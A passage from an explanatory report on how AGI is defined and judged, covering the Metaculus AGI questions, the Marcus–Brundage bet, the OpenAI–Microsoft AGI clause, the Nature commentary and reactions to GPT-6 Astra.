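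Either series can still show how opinion moves, because the bias should be similar each time. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. Some of the 2023 answers are already out of date. Respondents thought AI would have an even chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. Less than three years later, OpenAI disclosed a proof for one of them, Navier–Stokes, that an internal model had produced. The 2047 date reflects what researchers believed before that proof.

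Neither definition could settle a bet, because nobody can watch a machine do every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that used a more concrete version. It required machines to do over 90% of the tasks in O\*NET, a database of American occupations, better than the median person paid to do each of them in 2019. This gives a list of tasks, a pass mark, and a human standard that doesn't change as workers start to use AI. However, the machines only have to do this "collectively", so ten thousand narrow programs could meet the definition, which makes it closer to a definition of automation than of AGI.

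### Metaculus and "weakly general" AI

Since January 2020, Metaculus has had an open question on when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote criteria that leave much less to the imagination than the survey definitions do. The system must:

1. consistently pass a Turing test that meets the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, the lesser award in Hugh Loebner's competition, for conversation by text alone;
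2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of sentences such as "Ann thanked Beth because she had helped", where the reader has to work out who "she" is;
3. reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, working from images of the pages;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play;
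5. be a single unified system, able for example to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or to describe its progress in the game.

The question describes all of this as easy for a typical college-educated person, but three quarters of students who take the SAT don't meet the third criterion.

The last requirement is meant to rule out a combination of four specialised programs. It matters when counting how many criteria AI has met. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, considers three of the first four met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. That leaves only the Atari game. But those are three different models, so his tally doesn't show that a single system can meet all three criteria. A current model could probably manage the schemas and the SAT by itself.

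The Turing test is more doubtful. GPT-4.5's best-known pass came in Jones and Bergen's trial, where students and paid volunteers mostly made small talk for five minutes. To decide what the Loebner criterion meant, Metaculus' administrators looked at transcripts of past competitions, in which judges had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. This suggests a more demanding test than small talk. The competition can no longer settle the matter, because it has not taken place since 2019, and nobody ever won the silver prize.

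One version of the SAT criterion also allows no more than nine SAT exams in the training data. This was a sensible precaution against memorised answers in 2020. Developers now train models on a large part of the internet and seldom disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot check the condition, and most leading models probably do not meet it.

That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is hard for learning programs because the player has to do many things right before scoring any points. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it could learn the game quickly, but the ARC games wait for the player to move and the Atari game does not. A model may also have read guides to the game during training, in which case it is debatable whether it would be learning from the screen alone. The question requires somebody to have actually run this test, and developers have little commercial reason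 to do so.

The forecasts are odd enough to suggest that this matters. Metaculus gave a date of 11 December 2026 at around the turn of 2025.

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | 23 June 2028 | |
| November 2026 | | 15 April 2030 |

For a year and a half, the forecast date for weakly general AI stayed about two years away, even though AI improved enormously. The date for the harder question moved three years closer over roughly the same period. Forecasters may have real doubts about the Atari game, but it seems more likely that many of them are now guessing when somebody will run the test and when Metaculus will accept the result, rather than predicting what machines can do. The tasks are supposed to be easy, yet in mid-2026 the middle half of the Metaculus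 forecasts still ranged widely, from November 2026 to March 2032.

The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, came out. It says that only the single-system rule and the Atari game keep the question open. But GPT-3 could not play games, and Agent57 could not hold a conversation. The single-system rule is the part of the question that tests for generality, so these two programs did not resolve the question in spirit.

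A forum post titled *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* be dangerous makes nearly the opposite complaint. Someone could take a language model such as GPT-5 and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One set of weights would then do everything, and the model could talk about its reasoning, so it would count as unified. It might still be worse than before at anything unlike those tasks. This is a good objection, because the rule excludes a system made of separate parts but not one that somebody has prepared for these particular tests.

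### The harder question

The companion question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, dispenses with the Loebner Prize and the SAT. Its system must:

1. pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine;
2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent;
3. score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and 90% on average;
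4. solve at least 90% of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt;
5. be a single system in the same sense as before.

The question was still open in November 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters. Leading models passed the 90% average on MMLU in 2024, but errors in the answer key could make the rule about every subject harder to meet. If the key for one subject were wrong on 30% of its questions, a system that knew every correct answer would score 70% there and fail. Developers now seldom report APPS scores, so a forecaster may need to run the test privately to find out how current models perform.

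Robots are probably the main obstacle. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its general-purpose models on a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks by itself, and people working with its help needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, took under ten minutes to complete every task except repositioning a ball. This very fast progress came from improving the general model rather than building a special one for robots. Still, no system appears to have assembled a model car, which has hundreds of small parts, and one that has trouble with a ball is some way from doing so.

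In a Turing test of a commercial system, a judge can try to identify the machine by asking both players for something its developer forbids, such as a crude insult, and seeing which one refuses. A system could fail every time for this reason even if it were more intelligent than the judge and the human player. The developer could remove the restriction for the test, but only if it wanted the system to pass.

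According to a copy of the rules on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions, the question can resolve in three ways. A system can demonstrate all the abilities directly. Its developers can make a confident and credible statement that an existing system has them. Or a committee, made up of the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen, can decide by majority vote. The second route lets a company skip public demonstrations such as assembling a toy car, but its statement has to be about these criteria. The announcements of September 2026 didn't meet this requirement because they didn't refer to any particular test.

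The official date will be the day a report of the system first appeared, even if the committee only decides later that the system qualified. A forecaster can therefore lose in 2029 because of a system first reported in 2027.

Metaculus has mostly interpreted ageing criteria, as it did with the Loebner transcripts, rather than replacing them. This is fair to people who have already made forecasts, because a new test would change what they had predicted. A later question on the site, by a different author, instead starts afresh with its own definitions of a Turing test and of what makes one "long", so it doesn't depend on anybody's competition. But it has no forecasts from 2020, and the older questions are interesting in large part because of their long record of forecasts.

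Some people doubt that even the harder criteria are hard enough. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. Once the Metaculus question resolves, the Manifold market's creator will resolve the bet based on whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system an AGI.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later helped Hendrycks write his definition of AGI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In shortened form, the tasks are:

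1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer similar questions, including about what is only implied.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the New York Times, without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
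5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing existing libraries together.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
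10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Marcus had proposed similar bets before. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet on whether AI could do three out of five tasks. The bet with Brundage leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that it would not depend on advances in hardware.

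Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage pays $20,000 if he does. Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to expect to break even. The actual stakes are lower, because both men have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, and the winner chooses where both go. In about January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Brundage a 17% chance.

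The bet deals with feasibility better than the Metaculus questions do. A task counts if AI could do it by the deadline at a modest cost. The two men suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. They say a task should not fail just because nobody has tried it, for example because it would not be profitable. If *Montezuma's Revenge* were on this list, the judges could ask an engineer to spend a few weeks testing whether AI could play it well enough. They allow some tailoring to each task, because people also have to study screenwriting before they write a good screenplay, but they do not allow ten completely separate systems.

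The result depends on a panel of judges that Marcus and Brundage have to agree on. The panel may consult anyone it likes and take months. It also has to decide what "Oscar-caliber" means, whereas the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor fixes the number of judges, the hours of conversation and the ranking needed to win. When a reader asked about films whose endings puzzle human viewers too, Marcus replied that he would accept an answer that set out the considerations on each side.

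Other readers of Marcus and Brundage's announcement found gaps that may be harder to fill with discretion. One pointed out that the bet doesn't specify how often a system has to succeed, so someone could pick the one legal brief in a hundred that cites no invented cases. Another noted that 10,000 lines of code can be a routine website or a compiler, and that a line holds far more logic in some programming languages than in others.

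After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men tightened the wording of the mathematics task. They limited it to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already available in computer-checkable form, or that need only a limited amount of further reading. A system must then succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. This is far clearer than "arbitrary proofs", but it is also severe, because a system that succeeded with 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time.

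### How the ten tasks stand

According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. But he is one of the two parties to the bet, not one of its judges, and nobody seems to have tested a current model on the whole list under the agreed conditions.

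His verdict looks harsh on at least two tasks. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that it can learn new games, although the games were simple and the task covers "almost any" game. Astra also formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof, an extremely difficult example of the tenth task, though it has not yet done this for the 20 papers the task requires.

The proof bears on the ninth, since it concerns one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether the proof is a scientific discovery and whether it shifts a paradigm. A panel could test the less spectacular tasks, on films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs, in a few weeks. These are hard to judge because words like "reliably" and "obvious" set no error rate.

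Even if AI did all six tasks that an ordinary adult or an expert can do, Brundage would still need two of the last four to win. The formal proofs are a good candidate for one. The other would then have to be a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay or a great discovery. Forrester and readers of the announcement have objected that several of these tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI, since hardly anyone has done any of them.

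The objection limits what a victory for Marcus would show, though it doesn't make the bet unfair, because Brundage accepted the terms. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that a system is general, but they don't claim that seven would be evidence that it isn't. If a machine did the first six tasks and made a Nobel-worthy discovery but failed the rest, Brundage would lose the bet, yet few people would call the machine narrow. Marcus nevertheless relied on these tasks in his reply to Nvidia's Jensen Huang in September 2026.

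### Exact criteria against lasting ones

Exact criteria, such as whether a program has explored 24 rooms, have a serious advantage because nobody will argue about whether they have been met. The alternative is a vote on what "Pulitzer-caliber" means. People who forecast the Marcus–Brundage bet have to predict the taste of a panel as well as the progress of AI, and a probability of 17% doesn't show how much of their doubt is about each.

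But an exact criterion is a proxy for other abilities, and a machine can meet it without having them. In 2020, a machine that could read and solve a page of SAT problems would have been remarkable in many other ways too. A few years later, a model's SAT score was a poor guide to whether it could remember a conversation or control a robot. Deliberate efforts to pass a test make it a worse proxy. One reader of the Marcus–Brundage announcement observed that several companies compete to get their models past the tests for AGI, while none compete to get people past the latest intelligence test.

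A capable machine can also fail to meet the criteria for reasons unrelated to its abilities. The Loebner criterion refers to a competition that no longer takes place, the SAT criterion refers to training data that nobody can inspect, and the Atari criterion requires an experiment that nobody has a reason to run. Each of these problems can keep the question open.

It would help to write down at the start what should happen when a test disappears. For the Loebner criterion, the rule might have been:

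> The system must pass under the rules of the Loebner Silver Prize. If the competition has not taken place for two years, the question's author and two named experts will organise a test of the same length, with the same number of judges, and publish the transcripts. If they have not done so within another year, this criterion lapses and the question resolves on the remaining ones.

This would have kept the question answerable after 2019. The experts would still have had some discretion over whom to invite as judges and how rigorously to test the machine, but the forecasters would have chosen those experts in 2020, before anyone knew who would benefit from which answer.

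## OpenAI's economic definition and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Choosing who should judge whether AGI has been built was harder for OpenAI and Microsoft than for forecasters, who can name their experts before anyone knows who will benefit from the answer. From 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide whether it had.

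OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A 2024 copy of the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is even harder to test. *Our principles*, by chief executive Sam Altman (April 2026), restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

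### Measuring the charter's terms

"Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify what to count. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, a machine might outperform the clerks, programmers and accountants but not the care workers or builders.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does the machine outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker | 40 | $30,000 | $1.2m | No |
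| Builder | 20 | $40,000 | $0.8m | No |
| Clerk | 20 | $40,000 | $0.8m | Yes |
| Programmer | 10 | $120,000 | $1.2m | Yes |
| Accountant | 10 | $100,000 | $1.0m | Yes |

Whether the machine outperforms people at "most" work depends on the method of counting.

| What to count | Machine's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 60% | Yes |
| Workers | 40% | No |
| Pay | 60% | Yes |
| Pay, plus $1.2m for unpaid care at home | 48% | No |
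| Pay, after wages in the three automated jobs halve | 43% | No |

Looking after one's own children is valuable but unpaid, so anyone applying OpenAI's definition has to decide whether it counts as economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance at the University of Sydney, argues more broadly in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

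When a machine makes programming cheaper and wages fall, programming becomes a smaller part of the economy, so the machine could meet the definition one year and miss it the next without having changed. Fixing a base year would prevent this, as the 2019 survey did by comparing machines with the workers of that year.

The phrase "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. A machine that removes an appendix badly may still do it better than most people, who have no surgical training, so the comparison has to be with surgeons. The charter doesn't mention cost either, whereas the questions in the large surveys of AI researchers were about machines that were both better and cheaper than workers. It also matters whether one compares tasks or whole jobs. If every job consisted of ten tasks and a machine did nine of them better than people, it would outperform people at 90% of tasks but still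 be unable to replace any worker.

A tester could measure autonomy by how long a system works before someone has to step in, or by the share of assignments it finishes alone. OpenAI's definition requires systems to be "highly autonomous" but sets no threshold for either measure. A system may also be supervised even when it doesn't need to be. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman calls human oversight and control critical and wants to keep them forever. If a person signs off every report from an accounting system but has found nothing to correct in years, the system is able to work with high autonomy but isn't allowed any. Morris and colleagues would rate how well a system does the work separately from how much independence people give it, but OpenAI's definition combines the two.

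Small changes in wording also matter. VentureBeat quotes a later version from OpenAI that refers to "a highly autonomous system", which would exclude a thousand specialised programs that do most jobs between them. The charter's plural "systems" could include them. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's threshold as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a person or better. That version excludes manual work and lets a machine qualify by matching human performance. If only the three desk jobs in the invented economy counted as cognitive, the machine would outperform every worker whose job counted.

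Nobody appears to have published a measurement of any AI system against the charter's terms. Converting scores on tests of computer work into shares of the economy would require all the choices above.

### What depended on AGI in the Microsoft agreements

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the agreement's wording through OpenAI's public statements. In July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under a later statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system the board judged to be AGI.

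Accounts differ on what Microsoft thought of the clause. The Information reports that its executives had few reservations in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of them considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse it.

In December 2024, journalists reported that a 2023 agreement set a more concrete threshold. According to Willison, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Futurism calls this "sufficient AGI" and says OpenAI could also declare it, so the threshold may have supplemented the board's decision rather than replaced it.

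Because the reported wording was about systems *able* to generate the profits, somebody would have had to judge what was feasible, not just audit profits already made. The threshold also has little construct validity as a test of intelligence. A narrow program that was extremely good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a brilliant general system that its owner gave away would earn nothing. The threshold makes more sense as a commercial term, because it would have protected Microsoft's access until the technology could generate enough profit to pay investors what they were owed.

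Futurism also reports that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, though, and the charter's definition requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end when the panel confirmed AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not the panel had confirmed AGI, and these rights would include any models built after AGI.

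Under the published terms, the panel would check a declaration by OpenAI, but Microsoft had no way to request a ruling if OpenAI made none. This fitted the incentives. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%, so OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI early and little reason to delay. Fortune reports that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration.

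The October announcement didn't name the panel's members or describe the test they would use. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed, but they did not publish the definition.

Two months later they replaced these conditions with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

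| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What changes for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board | It gets no licence to the AGI |
| Reported 2023 threshold | Unclear; the test is the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not fully public |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | It loses its exclusive rights and its share of revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing; payments run through 2030 and the licence through 2032 |

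### Why the contract needed a judge

Two companies that share revenue can't leave a disagreement about AGI open for decades, as philosophers can. They need an answer by a particular day, from someone whose decision both must accept. A better definition would have helped OpenAI and Microsoft, but they could still have disagreed about whether a given system met it, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. A judge they both trusted could have settled the matter even with a vague definition.

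Reuters compares their agreement with contracts in other industries. Catastrophe bonds pay insurers after a disaster, and vague wording in early versions led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug by a certain date.

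These contracts avoid disputes by using a proxy or relying on an outside judge. Wind speed is an imperfect proxy for damage, since a strong wind may miss every building. Contracts that depend on FDA approval leave the agency to decide whether a drug is safe and effective. OpenAI and Microsoft tried both approaches, first with a profit threshold and then with an expert panel. But the FDA had established procedures and a long record of decisions before any of these mergers relied on it, whereas the AGI panel had no public record of decisions and its first case could have been worth billions.

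Fixed dates are much easier to apply, but they no longer serve the purpose of the original clause, which OpenAI meant to keep AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence, in line with its mission. If OpenAI built a system in 2027 that was undoubtedly AGI, Microsoft would still have a licence to it for another five years.

Reuters, citing The Information, reported in early 2026 that part of a large investment by Amazon in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI.

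### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary arguing that AGI already existed. It was written by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing-test trials). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case and includes replies from other philosophers.

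Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. People infer one another's intelligence from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and no single test is decisive. They argue that fairness requires the same standard for machines, and that language models already provide more evidence than people normally demand of one another.

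They then answer several objections:

- **Language models don't set their own goals.** Neither did the Oracle of Delphi, if one imagines it as something that answers accurately but only when asked. It would still be intelligent.
- **They have no bodies.** People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.
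- **They need far more data than children do.** A chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year.
- **They invent facts.** People also have false memories and state them confidently.

The commentary makes a good case against requiring perfection, since people are the standard and people make mistakes. Its weakness is that it infers intelligence from behaviour. Tim Maudlin, one of the philosophers who replied, argues that what an observer already knows about the speaker is legitimate evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple is real, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. The same difficulty arises when a machine passes a bar exam.

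Maudlin also objects that a lookup table with a reply for every possible input could produce all the right answers without any intelligence. Like Searle's Chinese Room, this objection applies to defining intelligence by behaviour, but not to forecasting what a machine will do.

Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the reply about bodies. If AGI means doing almost everything that humans can do cognitively, the definition is already centred on humans. Some of those cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, so it is odd to call it an anthropocentric bias to require them. The alien on the radio might be intelligent without being an AGI under Chen and colleagues' definition.

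The chess comparison depends on defining intelligence as the skill a player ends up with. Chollet defines it as the efficiency of learning, so on his view the master who learned more slowly would be less intelligent, other things being equal. Musser reports in Scientific American that Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, holds a similar view, that a truly intelligent system should be able to learn better than people do while reading far less.

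In their reply about goals, Chen and colleagues concede that language models, including coding agents, typically act only when a user gives them a task, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires a high degree of autonomy, so someone could accept everything in the commentary and still deny that AGI in OpenAI's sense has arrived.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, places the arrival even earlier. He tells Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". In his view, predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a program that masters it can do an open-ended range of other things. He and Peter Norvig had already made this case in 2023. They count a system as AGI if it is general, however poorly it performs, so they could agree with someone who demands human-level performance about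 every test result and still disagree about whether the system is AGI.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing for journalists, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. According to Information Age, he pointed to its ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person.

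When journalists asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

Brockman was more careful in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to "cross most people's AGI threshold". Taken literally, this is a prediction about opinion, like Turing's prediction about how people would come to talk about thinking machines. A poll could test whether people had begun to call such systems AGI, but it would not show that they all meant the same thing by it. Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it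 hasn't played out like that at all".

A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells OpenAI many of its chips, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so both executives stood to gain if people believed the claim. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

Gary Marcus replied to Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This claim is close to testable and follows the logic of ARC-AGI, since a single example would show that Astra isn't AGI if AGI has to match people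 at everything. Walsh did not give an example, and one trivial failure would not rule out AGI under definitions that require only "most" work or "almost all" tasks.

Johnson objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. For "generally smarter than humans", she asked which humans, at what, and with what tools and memory. She calls AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", meaning that better scores cannot settle what the scores are supposed to show. She doesn't believe that Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a definition is an equally good reason not to say confidently that it isn't one. By her argument, nobody can assess Huang's claim until he explains what he meant.

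Altman's position was unclear. Reuters quotes him as saying in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. In 2026, shortly before Brockman's remarks, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested that it was "sort of" here or at least close. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had proposed the much more demanding benchmark of 10% growth in the world economy. Statisticians could check that figure, but it would measure how widely people had adopted AI, and a very capable machine could exist for years before the economy grew that fast.

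### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society reported that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so it could not check their claims directly. It instead compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

The results were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended on the harness. The Society found no direct test of Astra for some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

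The Society also pointed out that a stronger OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it. This matters for any definition that requires a single system. If Huang had claimed only that AGI existed somewhere inside OpenAI, the proof would have been relevant evidence, though from only one field.

For Turing's imitation game, the comparison lists only "prior GPT evidence", from models that came before Astra. This is more defensible than crediting Astra with a stronger model's results, because a newer model can usually do what its weaker predecessor could. But only a new trial would show whether Astra passes, since GPT-4.5 did much better in the Turing test with a persona than without one, and a developer might train a later model not to pretend to be human.

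### Criteria, values or no milestone

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) offers a procedure for judging definitions of AGI before anyone applies them. Aguilera Briones asks whether independent evaluators could use a definition to reach a public verdict. He rates five qualities as low, partial or high and deliberately gives no total.

| Definition | Can people test it? | Does it require breadth? | Is it explicit about autonomy? | Is the standard of comparison clear? | Is it stable over time? |
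|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks the claimant chooses | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

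A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft was weak by these standards because OpenAI wrote the definition, stood to gain from the verdict and issued it.

Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to the common argument that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The argument succeeds only if the person making it can choose the tasks. The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the argument sound like Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but theirs requires systems to match such an adult in all ten domains. This diagnosis is useful and doesn't depend on the paper's test scores, which are from 2024 and 2025 and out of date.

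The ratings themselves are less reliable. Aguilera Briones assigned them all himself and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other evaluators would agree. He rates the charter as only partly explicit about autonomy because he thinks its position is unstated, but he overlooks the words "highly autonomous". The "partial" rating may still be fair, since the charter doesn't specify how much autonomy counts as "highly". His "high" rating for Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of comparison seems generous, because they haven't reported how real adults score on the whole test. His procedure also gives no basis for choosing between their definition and Chollet's, which measure different things but have identical ratings.

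The ratings also depend on what the definition is used for. Aguilera Briones points out that a regulator who wants an early warning should tolerate some false alarms, while a body that issues public verdicts should not, so a definition that suits one could be bad for the other.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) treats the choice of purpose as the main issue. It describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so people with different values will define AGI differently, and more data about machines won't make them agree. OpenAI's charter gives priority to paid work, as does a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Leaving out physical tasks is also a choice about what matters. Blili-Hamelin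 and colleagues want more people to take part in these choices, which large companies now dominate.

The invented economy supports them on this point, because whether the machine does "most" work depends on whether unpaid care counts as work, and no experiment can decide that. But values only determine which question to ask. Once people agree to measure work by its pay in a given year, whether a machine outperforms accountants is a matter of fact that even someone who dislikes the definition can check. Wide participation in choosing the definition is a reasonable demand for a law that would apply to everyone, but two people making a bet only need a definition they both accept.

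The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 against treating AGI as a milestone. In their view, no threshold of ability brings sudden economic effects, because businesses need years to adapt their work to a new technology. A declaration of AGI would therefore not call for any particular action by companies or governments. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their payment terms and kept working together, and Microsoft's rights did not change when Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era.

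Their argument is weaker for abilities that could matter before businesses adapt to them. For example, a system that can do AI research without human help might have large effects inside a single company. But that is a reason to watch for that particular ability, which a system could have without being an AGI by most of the definitions above.

If OpenAI dropped the milestone, it would also have to rewrite a promise in its charter. OpenAI commits there to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that test requires a forecast of AGI as well as a definition, and the charter does not specify who would make the forecast. If AGI is now a "spiritual concept", a rival cannot show that it has met the condition.

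## Whole brain emulation: the 2008 roadmap's levels and success criteria

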